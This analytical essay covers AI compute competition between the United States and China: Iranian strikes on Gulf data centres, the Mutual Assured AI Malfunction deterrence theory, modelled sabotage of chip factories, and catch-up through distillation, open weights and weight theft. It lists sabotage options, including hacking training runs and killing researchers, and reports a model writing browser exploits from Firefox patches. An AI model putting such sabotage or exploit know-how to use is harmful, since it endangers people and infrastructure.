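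The Yandex attack is the most relevant to AI. Mint reports that the three sites housed supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia would struggle to replace because of export controls. Nobody outside Yandex seems to know how many chips the drones destroyed, and the lasting effect on Russian AI is uncertain. The other targets mostly stored data and ran ordinary software, so their customers could move to another data centre. A developer that lost a cluster of several hundred thousand AI chips would have trouble finding another of that size available.

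AI sites also tend to be far larger, which makes them easier to hit, and they are more expensive to lose. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, reports an estimated cost of at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity. It also reports that OpenAI, which was to be the first tenant of a 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, had not signed a lease more than six months after the strikes. OpenAI may have had other reasons to hesitate, but if the war contributed to the delay, Iran reduced the compute that America's allies will have in future without hitting the complex.

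America's compute lead and nuclear arsenal did not protect its data centres in the Gulf from Iran. This is a weak test of deterrence, though, because the United States was already bombing Iran. Iran was suffering the punishment whether or not it attacked the data centres, so r was close to q in the inequality (q − r) × C > G. A country at peace with the United States would have much more to lose by attacking them.

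Owners can protect data centres to some extent. Stokel-Walker quotes Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, who suggests putting screens around generators and ventilation equipment and hanging nets to hinder aerial reconnaissance. Nets would do little against the kind of missile that hit Datagroup. Emirati officials have discussed building underground and placing anti-drone defences nearby. But most of the industry's security standards were written to keep out intruders on foot, and aviation law generally forbids private operators to jam or shoot down drones without permission.

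### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built a theory of deterrence on this vulnerability a year before the Iranian strikes. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Their reasoning runs like this:

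1. One state approaches superintelligence ahead of everyone else.
2. Its rivals fear that it will use the system to dominate them, or lose control of it.
3. AI projects rely on expensive, exposed equipment that takes a long time to replace, so the rivals are able to sabotage them.
4. The rivals threaten sabotage and, if the leader carries on, begin it.
5. The leader expects this and gives up trying to get superintelligence alone.

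MAIM reverses the case for a compute lead, because the state that is behind makes the threat and the leader holds back. A larger lead does not protect the leader and may bring an attack sooner. The theory applies to whichever country is ahead. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article in TIME, imagines Beijing in front and suggests that Washington might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres.

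Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is mainly deterrence by denial, because the saboteur acts before the leader finishes and tries to make the project fail. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM does not work through retaliation, unlike mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other in revenge. MAIM also involves a good deal of compellence, since the leader's project is already under way.

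In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tests the argument by treating the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney lists what China might do, from mild to extreme: hack training runs, secretly pay criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections, assassinate leading researchers, fire conventional missiles at data centres, use small nuclear weapons against them, or explode nuclear weapons high above the United States to wreck electronics across the country.

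Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States got superintelligence alone. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months. If sabotage did cause such a delay, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of them hold.

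Delaney makes clear that these estimates are his own guesses, and his method may understate MAIM's chances. The second step counts only cases in which China attacks. But MAIM would work best if fear of an attack kept the United States from racing for superintelligence, so that no sabotage took place. Delaney mentions this possibility, but his 25% estimate excludes it.

### Thresholds, visibility and escalation

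No event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion marks the moment when an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack. Delaney concludes that even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, happens gradually. The United States could keep adding chips and enlarging its training runs a little at a time, and China might never see an obvious moment to act.

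The usual reply is that a threat can work without an exact threshold. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but Delaney thinks Russia would be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would. China could also reveal its limits gradually, by hacking a training run first and leaving time for talks before doing anything worse. This reply is only partly convincing, because both sides can see an aircraft cross a border, while China might not know how advanced an American project was, and Washington might not know how advanced Beijing thought the project was.

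Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI closely, because he doubts that American developers can keep it out. He is less sure that Beijing would understand what it found. Influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of AI model will lead to superintelligence, and a sudden breakthrough could catch them unprepared. Pruet and colleagues warned that an advance inside a small data centre might also be impossible to detect. A government with poor information could let a dangerous project finish or bomb one that was years from success.

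Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand access to one another's projects. An AI inspector might read a rival's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement. That would be very useful if it worked, but its supporters say researchers still have to develop it, so for now states would have to rely on spies.

China might not need to sabotage American AI projects if it can steal their models. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and so stay competitive. He also thinks that countries could protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate even against a rival with superintelligence. In either case, China would have less reason to fear being dominated, and the second step of MAIM would not hold. A compute lead still matters, because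 a stolen model needs chips to run. Delaney notes that China might be unable to compete even with the same models if it could run far fewer copies of them.

The most serious objection to MAIM is that sabotage could escalate. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with one another, and a missile attack on a data centre in Tennessee or Texas could start one. Many data centres serve banks, hospitals and armed forces as well as AI developers, so an attack might look like the start of a much larger war. MAIM's defenders respond that the saboteur would begin with hacking, which governments already tolerate to some extent, and that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably agree to slow its own AI in return for American restraint.

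Delaney argues that a government that wants MAIM to succeed should build data centres in remote places, so that sabotage kills fewer people, and avoid the very highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see inside and have an alternative to missiles. Any leading state would be hard to persuade, because it would have to leave its most valuable projects open to foreign hackers for the sake of stability. Criminals and terrorists could exploit the same weaknesses.

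MAIM may also be wrong about how a state that is behind and afraid would react. An essay for the Lowy Institute argues that if the first state to build human-level AI wins everything, both sides will rush to switch on unsafe systems first. The essay treats the winner's advantage as practically unlimited. That is a large assumption, but MAIM's second step depends on something close to it. If the advantage is that large, a state that is only slightly behind may prefer racing to sabotage.

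According to War on the Rocks, there is little public evidence that the Chinese government currently sees an American breakthrough in AI as a threat that calls for extreme measures. A leader who doesn't expect superintelligence has no reason to start a war to prevent it, but the government's view could change quickly.

### How much time an attack would buy

A saboteur would also need to know how long an attack would hold its rival back. A quantitative model of strikes on American and Chinese compute puts the delay at roughly one to five years. It works in four steps:

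1. It sets the amount of effective compute needed to train an AI system of a given ability, up to superintelligence. Effective compute combines the number and speed of the chips with the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms halve the processing needed to train a model, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.
2. It projects the compute each country will have, using a forecast of world growth and Epoch AI's data on clusters and models. China starts with about 14% of the world total, which falls to 9% by the time of the attack because the projection assumes that controls on imports, smuggling and renting become tighter.
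3. It estimates how fast software improves, which depends partly on the compute available for experiments.
4. It removes the compute that an attack would destroy and works out when the country would now reach the target. The difference between the two dates is the delay.

The attacks come in three sizes.

| Attack | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The largest data centres, or the factories that make and package advanced chips | Data centres alone: very little delay. Factories alone: nearly ten times as much at best, if the attack comes early |
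| Medium | Both | Not much more delay at best, but still effective when the attack comes later |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of new compute every month | The longest delay |

Bombing data centres achieves little by itself because a fast-growing industry soon replaces them. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and plans to double its total every year. An attack destroys 90 units, but the country still adds the 100 it had planned for the first year and the 200 for the second. After one year it has 110 units instead of 200, and after two years it has 310 instead of 400. By then, the 90 lost units are less than a quarter of what it would have had.

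Chip factories are better targets than data centres because destroying them prevents future chips from being made. The world has fewer than a dozen of the most advanced chip factories and packaging plants, and destroying them would probably eliminate over 90% of new compute for years. Many are in Taiwan, where the silicon shield is supposed to deter such an attack. But the attacker would have to strike before anyone had built a system frightening enough to justify it, because by the time the danger was obvious, the leader would already have installed most of the chips it needed.

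In the model, no attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of more than three years. To cause a delay that long, the attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, and a single site might contain several buildings that had to be destroyed separately.

The victim could recover faster by pooling its surviving compute. In the model, its government can take nine-tenths of that compute and give it to the leading AI company, which uses all of it for AI research. This nearly cancels the effect of the medium attack. For example, if the leading company owned a fifth of the country's compute before the war and the attack destroyed 70% of the total, nine-tenths of the remainder would be 27% of the original amount, so the company would have more than before. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could also increase the leading American company's compute if it frightened Washington into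 pooling American chips while most of them still worked.

Such an attack would be much harder for China than for the United States. China would have to hit more targets, farther from home, with forces less able to reach them. It also depends on Nvidia chips, both legal and smuggled, so destroying the factories that make them would hurt its own AI industry. An American counterattack could then leave it further behind than before. MAIM is supposed to let the laggard restrain the leader, but by these calculations China, the current laggard, is much less able than the United States to threaten large-scale strikes.

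How long an attack delays a country depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress. Suppose an attack leaves a country with a tenth of the processing power it needs and no way to get more chips. If its algorithms become three times as efficient every year, it makes up the difference in about two years. If they improve by only 50% a year, it needs nearly six. The strike model assumes that AI will speed up its own development, which makes efficiency rise very quickly near the end and keeps the delays short. If that assumption is wrong, attacks would cause considerably longer delays.

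But slower progress would also weaken the motive for attacking. A state would risk nuclear war over a rival's AI project only if it expected the project to improve explosively, which is when an attack would gain the least time. If progress were slow, the state that was behind could delay its rival for longer but would also have more time to catch up peacefully.

Other assumptions may overstate the victim's resilience. The model assumes that the country continues its building programme at full speed, although investors and insurers may not want to pay for data centres that an enemy has promised to bomb. It also assumes that the government can pool surviving chips freely, but these would be in scattered buildings, which would suit inference better than a large training run. The model includes only attacks on compute, so it leaves out the further damage that attacks on power stations or researchers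 might do.

Even with these doubts, an attack that destroyed most American AI chips might leave the United States ahead. Epoch AI puts the American share of AI compute at 72% and China's at about 10%. At those shares, China would have to destroy about 86% of American compute, and lose none of its own, just to draw level. It would then have to stop the United States from rebuilding faster.

This should make an attack less tempting, but it does not make compute as survivable as a nuclear-armed submarine, which can retaliate within hours. A country that needs two years to rebuild its data centres may still win the race for better AI, but it can't use the chips it has lost to respond to an invasion already under way.

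### Striking before the gap becomes decisive

The further behind a country fears it will fall, the more reason it has to attack. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) divides the competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. The second phase is probably the most dangerous for deterrence, because the laggard can see that its rival is about to get AGI, and the rival does not yet have the weapons that AGI might help it build.

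A CNAS report advises the United States to prepare in case it falls behind China in developing AGI. It recommends that the government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and get ready to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China develops it first. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) names Jacob Stokes as the report's author. According to a South China Morning Post story quoted by ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*, Stokes was more explicit when he presented the report, urging American agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres.

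Stokes recommends preparation, and nothing in his report suggests that the American government has decided to attack anyone. If an American analyst can propose such preparation while the United States is well ahead, analysts in Beijing can presumably make the same argument with much more urgency, because they would be watching their country's position get worse, as the Americans who talked of preventive war after the Soviet bomb test were.

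The inequality shows when this fear could overcome the danger of retaliation. Let L be the harm that the laggard expects if its rival gains a decisive lead, p the chance that this will happen, and s the share of the harm that an attack would prevent. The gain from attacking is then

G = p × s × L.

Suppose L is 1,000 and an attack would prevent a fifth of the harm, because it would cause only a short delay. The laggard also sees a 15% chance that attacking will lead to a nuclear war in which it would lose 1,000, an expected loss of 150. If it puts the chance of a decisive American lead at 50%, the expected gain from attacking is 100, which is less than the expected loss, so the threat of nuclear war deters it. If it puts that chance at 90%, the expected gain is 180 and it attacks.

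The leading country can lower p by convincing the rival that its lead will not become decisive, lower L by offering believable guarantees, or lower s by making its compute harder to destroy. But people who want a compute lead to deter China usually try to raise p and L by describing the advantage as overwhelming and permanent. A RAND study quoted in the newsletter Import AI found that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first country to keep them. Premises 2 and 5 of the case for a compute lead, that AI gives power and that the lead lasts, are therefore also the beliefs most likely to prompt a rival to attack the leading country's data centres.

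CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and that might take a long time or fail. A country that accepted this would have less to fear from falling behind, and so might be less tempted to strike.

In the example, the threat of nuclear war protects the leader's data centres. Unlike nuclear weapons, which can deter attacks on themselves if enough of them survive, a compute lead must rely on the nuclear arsenal for protection. It would need that protection most while it was still growing.

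A leader could also try to make an attack useless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take this approach from the Cold War, when the superpowers made their nuclear forces less vulnerable. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough that a rival would gain little by attacking it. This is nearly the opposite of leaving data centres exposed so that MAIM can work. Resilience would lower s, but if China were relying on sabotage as its last protection, it might see American data centres being hardened and decide that it had to act before the work was finished.

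## How followers copy a capability with less compute

A rival that cannot destroy the leader's data centres may still build the same capability with far fewer chips. The Soviet Union took four years to end the American nuclear monopoly. If followers can copy an AI capability faster than that, a compute lead gives its owner an exclusive threat for only a short time.

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Kyle Dotterrer, an Army captain who researches AI at West Point, argues that followers can copy a leader's AI capabilities. The physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for almost a century, yet only nine countries have built a nuclear weapon, because governments can withhold enriched uranium and precision machinery. In AI, researchers publish the important ideas, others reproduce them within months or even weeks, and companies sell the chips around the world.

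A country that copies a nuclear bomb's design still has to produce the material for it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The Soviet Union could not test its bomb until August 1949, largely because it first had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract the plutonium.

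Dotterrer is less convincing about chips. Anyone can buy ordinary ones, but very few factories make the best, and China's shortage of them suggests that export controls have some effect. The more important difference between AI and nuclear weapons is how quickly a follower's need for the scarce material falls. AI developers have cut the compute needed to train a model of a given ability by roughly two-thirds every year. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and although later designs used less, the amount required never fell that fast.

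### Why some weapons are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become too complex for a rising country to catch up easily by using the leader's research without paying for it. They dispute the "advantage of backwardness" that political scientists have often assumed such a country has. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. China has had much more trouble building a fighter as good as America's, despite modern communications and a huge spying effort. In an interview with Gady (2019), they argued that complexity has also made industrial espionage and reverse engineering much less useful.

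Engineers learn much of what they know about a complex weapon by practice and never write it down. Such tacit knowledge can hardly be stolen, according to the former defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, quoted in a War on the Rocks article.

Training a frontier model also takes tacit knowledge, since engineers have to keep many thousands of chips working together for months. But China already has people who can do this. DeepSeek's R1, which rivalled the best American systems in January 2025, had roughly 200 authors. Dotterrer cites an analysis that found nearly all of them had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had never studied anywhere else.

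A trained model is also much easier to reproduce than a fighter, because it can be copied as a file. The cases in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* are ships and aircraft, which a country has to manufacture one at a time even if it has perfect plans. The Diplomat (2019) objected that the paper's argument works for the most advanced weapons but may have little bearing on simpler ones, such as cruise missiles. AI hacking software is probably closer to the cruise missile. The argument fits the making of advanced chips much better, and it also fits building AI into an armed force.

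### Published ideas and open-weight models

The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is public, and so are most of the basic methods for teaching models to reason and follow instructions. DeepSeek built R1 by combining techniques largely from Western research, and other Chinese developers built on DeepSeek's work within months.

Dotterrer claims that leading developers still publish detailed reports on their methods. This is less true of American companies than it used to be. OpenAI described the architecture, training data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, take this as a sign that new methods increasingly stay inside the leading companies. Secrecy slows followers down but seldom stops them for long, because methods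 still spread when someone leaks them, when employees change jobs, or when another team has the same idea.

Open-weight models spread capabilities more directly, because the user doesn't have to train anything. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, volunteers produced improved versions within weeks, including some that ran on much weaker hardware.

By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so open weights helped China less than they helped countries and criminals with little compute of their own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to the flaws and wrote attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six Firefox releases,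 for about $1,000 each. This gives defenders a reason to ship fixes faster, but it also lets a government with a few thousand dollars threaten a kind of attack that once took a skilled team.

### Distillation

A follower can also learn from a model it can't download. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model through an ordinary account, keeps the good answers and trains its own model on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this lets a developer use the answer to one expensive query repeatedly, which is attractive to a company short of chips.

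In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents on training AI models with the output of American ones. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve an Alibaba model. Other teams used American models to write training material in languages other than Chinese, or to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem. Companies have since developed software to automate the process.

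Distillation isn't illegal, and developers in other countries do it too. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors.

In *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026), Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that chip controls cannot protect a lead from distillation, since every answer a company sells gives away some of what it paid to develop. He cites a 2023 Stanford project that produced a model with abilities similar to Llama's for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Llama. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because the Stanford team started with a Llama model that Meta had already trained and spent the $600 making it better at following instructions. A follower distilling a frontier model still needs a good model of its own to start from, and training one takes a lot of compute.

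American and Chinese sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. American officials want support for a crackdown and Chinese developers want credit for their work, so both sides have something to gain from their version. Elbaum thinks it highly likely that distillation explains a significant part of the catch-up but concedes that the exact share would be hard to measure.

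Distillation may copy military skills less well than general ones. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than earlier open-weight models but trailed the leading American ones by a wide margin and failed at the hardest levels. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. That would make sense if the American models refused most requests for working attacks, because there would then be few such answers to train on.

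A government could protect a military model completely from distillation by never letting outsiders use it, but a secret model can't deter anyone.

### Stealing a model

A spy who copies a model's weights, the parameters adjusted in training, gets the whole model without using any compute to train it and needs only enough chips to run it. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, governments and perhaps major terrorist groups to attempt such theft.

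Stolen model weights are much more useful than the plans Fuchs passed to Moscow. The Soviet Union needed four years to turn his information into a bomb, but a stolen model works as soon as the thief loads it onto suitable chips. The need for tacit knowledge makes a fighter jet hard to copy, but it does little to protect a model, because a thief can use the model without understanding how the developer trained it.

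The thief may need that knowledge to build the next model, though. A theft delivers only one model, and Elbaum puts the interval between frontier releases at four to six months, so a thief who wanted to keep up would have to keep stealing. A successful theft could also stay secret. The leader might then make a threat believing that only it had a certain capability, when its rival had been running the same model for months.

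### Why models need less compute every year

The compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls over time as algorithms improve. This trend, called algorithmic efficiency, lets followers do more with the chips they already have.

Pilz and colleagues separate it from the falling price of hardware. Money buys a quantity of computation, and how much it buys depends on the price of chips. Algorithms then turn the computation into performance. If f_h stands for the first step and f_a for the second, a developer that invests i dollars gets performance

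p = f_a(f_h(i)).

According to research that Pilz and colleagues cite, the computation available per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for an image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost of the task about 160-fold in four years. The actual fall was close to that. Training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

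Export controls can slow a follower's hardware gains, but they have little effect on its gains from better algorithms, which are mostly ideas. The rate at which algorithms improve is therefore very important, and researchers' estimates of it vary widely. For image recognition, one study found that algorithms became about 1.7 times as efficient each year from 2012 to 2019, while the estimate that the compute needed halves every nine months works out to 2.5 times a year. For language models, Dotterrer estimates about three times a year, and the highest estimates are around 60 times a year.

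The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. A low estimate usually counts only improvements in training methods. A high one compares the first model to reach some level of capability with a later model that reached it using much less compute, whatever the reason. The later model may have better data, or its developer may have distilled the first one. The choice of test also matters, because developers can prepare a model for a popular test and raise its score without making it much better at anything else.

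The amount of compute a follower appears to save can vary greatly depending on which models are compared. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The table gives three comparisons from its data.

| Earlier or larger model | Later or smaller model | Time between releases | Ratio of training compute | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
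| GPT-4 (March 2023) | DeepSeek-V3 | 21 months | 6 to 1 | 126 and 133 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Kimi K2.5 | Under 6 months | 11 to 1 | 150 and 148 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Qwen3-235B | 16 days | 104 to 1 | 147 and 146 |

The first pair implies that efficiency improves about 2.8 times a year, and somewhat more if one allows for DeepSeek-V3's higher score. The second pair implies about 170 times a year. The third would give a number too large to mean anything, because algorithms did not improve a hundredfold in 16 days. xAI simply seems to have used far more compute than it needed for that score, or Alibaba did unusually well on the tests. (Epoch labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.)

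The higher estimates have some merit for a question about deterrence, because it matters little why a follower needs less compute. But they include distillation, so part of the estimated rate depends on the follower's continued access to the leader's models.

### How long catching up takes

A short formula shows how these rates combine. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower and has just trained a model with a new capability. The compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of a every year, and the follower's own compute grows by a factor of g. After t years the requirement is 1/a^t of what it was, and the follower has g^t times the compute it started with. It reaches the leader's present capability when (a × g)^t = R, which gives

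t = ln R / (ln a + ln g).

If the leader has ten times the follower's compute, the compute required for the capability falls by a factor of three each year, and the follower's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, then the follower's wait, t, is 2.30 / (1.10 + 0.92), or about 1.1 years. A 100-to-1 lead would only double the wait to 2.3 years, because the follower's effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year.

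The formula also shows when chip controls work. The table compares a follower whose compute keeps growing with one whose compute stops growing, with the lead at ten to one in both cases.

| Compute requirement falls each year by a factor of | Follower's compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Follower's compute does not grow |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 months | 25 months |
| 10 | 9 months | 12 months |
| 60 | 6 months | 7 months |

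Freezing China's compute would delay it by almost a year if algorithms improve threefold a year, but by about a month if they improve sixtyfold. So people who argue about whether controls work may really be disagreeing about how fast algorithms improve.

The leader builds better models while the follower catches up. If both countries' compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the leader still has ten times as much when the follower matches its old model, and the follower is still 14 months behind. If the leader's compute grows threefold a year while the follower's grows 2.5-fold, the leader's advantage rises from tenfold to about 17-fold in three years, and the lag grows to 17 months. A capability can therefore spread to everyone who wants it even though the lag between leader and follower does not shrink.

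The formula covers only the training of one model, so a follower that has caught up in training may still be able to run far fewer copies than the leader. The formula also assumes that the follower can use the leader's ideas as soon as they exist. If the leader kept its best methods secret, the wait would be longer than the formula predicts.

### Why better algorithms also help the leader

Rising compute efficiency does not necessarily erode a compute lead, because it helps the leader as well as followers. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of efficiency gains. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect raises the level that each developer, including the leader, can reach with the compute it has.

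Suppose that breaking into a poorly defended network takes a model trained with 100 units of compute, and breaking into a well-defended one takes 1,000. The leader has 100 units and the follower has 10, so only the leader can break into the poorly defended network, and neither can break into the well-defended one. If algorithms then become ten times as efficient, the follower can break into the poorly defended network, but the leader can now also break into the well-defended one.

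Pilz and colleagues think the leader may even pull further ahead, because it invests more every year and discovers some improvements first. They also describe cases in which it loses its advantage, such as tasks where performance has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the best developer has almost no room to improve, and everyone else has caught up. Recognising a missile truck in a clear satellite photograph may soon be like this, if it isn't already. Once two countries can both find nearly every truck their satellites photograph, the one with the better model gains little from it.

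In direct contests, such as trading or litigation, a slight advantage can matter a great deal because only the better side wins. Hacking is partly such a contest. A leader with a better model could find and fix the flaws in its own software before a weaker model found them, which would make the follower's copied capability less useful. A better model helps less where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxin designed with a mediocre model, for which even an excellent model might not find a cure.

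Copying hurts an AI leader less than it hurt the United States in 1949, but it happens much sooner and keeps happening. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even a crude, old bomb has huge consequences, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The Soviet Union copied a four-year-old American design and got a weapon that could destroy New York, but a country that copies a year-old AI model may find that the leader has already fixed the flaws that model can exploit.

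A leader can still use a new capability to threaten its rival during the months when nobody else has it. But a rival that expects to have the same capability within about a year has good reason to delay its challenge rather than give up its aims. The leader can reply that it will have something better by then. To deter a patient rival, it would have to persuade the rival that a capability neither of them has seen will matter as much as the last one.

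### How far behind followers were in 2026

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the latest date on which no closed model had been significantly better. This test favors open-weight models because it treats two models as equal when their scores are too close to separate statistically. When Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

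Open-weight models are a fair guide to Chinese AI because China makes the leading ones, though Alibaba and others keep some models closed. In July Tarun Chhabra estimated a slightly longer American lead of six to nine months, but he works for Anthropic, which wants tighter controls.

AISI put the lag in cyber tasks at four to seven months. On short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On long simulated attacks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The lag in AISI's tests had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch measured a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, but it used different cyber tests, so the lag may not have grown.

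A follower only a few months behind can have much less capable models. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and performed like a model from before the jump. CAISI judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it was released. A rival facing an attack would care much more about this difference in ability than about the length of the lag.

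The true lag may also be longer than measured. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers prepare more for the public ones. It also notes that American companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compared the two kinds of test and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But testers often run private tests on Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly and make the gap look too large.

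Most of these lags are much shorter than the 14 months the formula gives for a tenfold compute lead. For the lag to be seven months, the follower's effective compute would have to grow about 52-fold a year instead of 7.5-fold. If its chips account for a factor of 2.5 in that growth, its efficiency would have to improve about 21-fold a year, well above what better algorithms alone seem to provide. Distillation probably explains some of the difference, as do test scores that overstate the follower's capability. Comparing national totals may also be misleading, because a Chinese company can concentrate its chips on one training run, while American companies compete with one another and use much of their compute to serve customers.

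### The curbs of November 2026

American companies and the US government tried to close two of these channels in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic stepped up their defences against distillation, and the Commerce Department's rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November. A week later Reuters published the first account of what had happened to Chinese developers, which The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

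According to two unnamed people, Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but was behind schedule. One of them blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and thought the new limits on compute could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases, but expected the gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

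VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) is better evidence about distillation than about rented chips. Z.ai was already late when the rental rule was only a week old, and the report notes that data centres with Chinese customers have a grace period until 17 February 2027. Some may have cut those customers off early. Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October. But the longer delays at Z.ai and Moonshot were still forecasts.

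The evidence is weak in other ways too. Everyone quoted on the delays was anonymous, and developers everywhere miss release dates. A Chinese company might prefer to blame foreign restrictions for a model that wasn't ready, while American officials and AI companies would like the curbs to look effective. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the improvements in Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's design.

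Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that blocking distillation should have its main effect sooner than limiting rented chips. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of data, which takes most of the compute, and then refine it for particular tasks, when answers from other models are most useful. Blocking distillation therefore slows the updates that companies release between flagship models, while limiting rented chips delays the flagships themselves.

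Chinese developers were already looking for ways around both. After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Blocking distillation works only if every company with a good enough model does it. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claims a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm that, the pressure on Z.ai's compute will have helped produce a more efficient model.

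The catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of the rental rule's possible effect. If China lost a third of its compute, about the share the Institute for Progress expected it to rent abroad, a ten-to-one American lead would become 15 to one and the lag would rise from 14 months to 16. If China's compute also only doubled each year instead of growing 2.5-fold, the lag would be 18 months. The effect on a single company could be much bigger. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on data centres abroad, while other developers use more Chinese hardware.

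Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind if efforts against distillation have further success, but it gave no source for that figure. In September, Mozilla had estimated a lag of three to six months for open-weight models. The article also reported that the best public American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index of AI ability and the best Chinese one 47, but a recent change to the index's method had hurt Chinese models.

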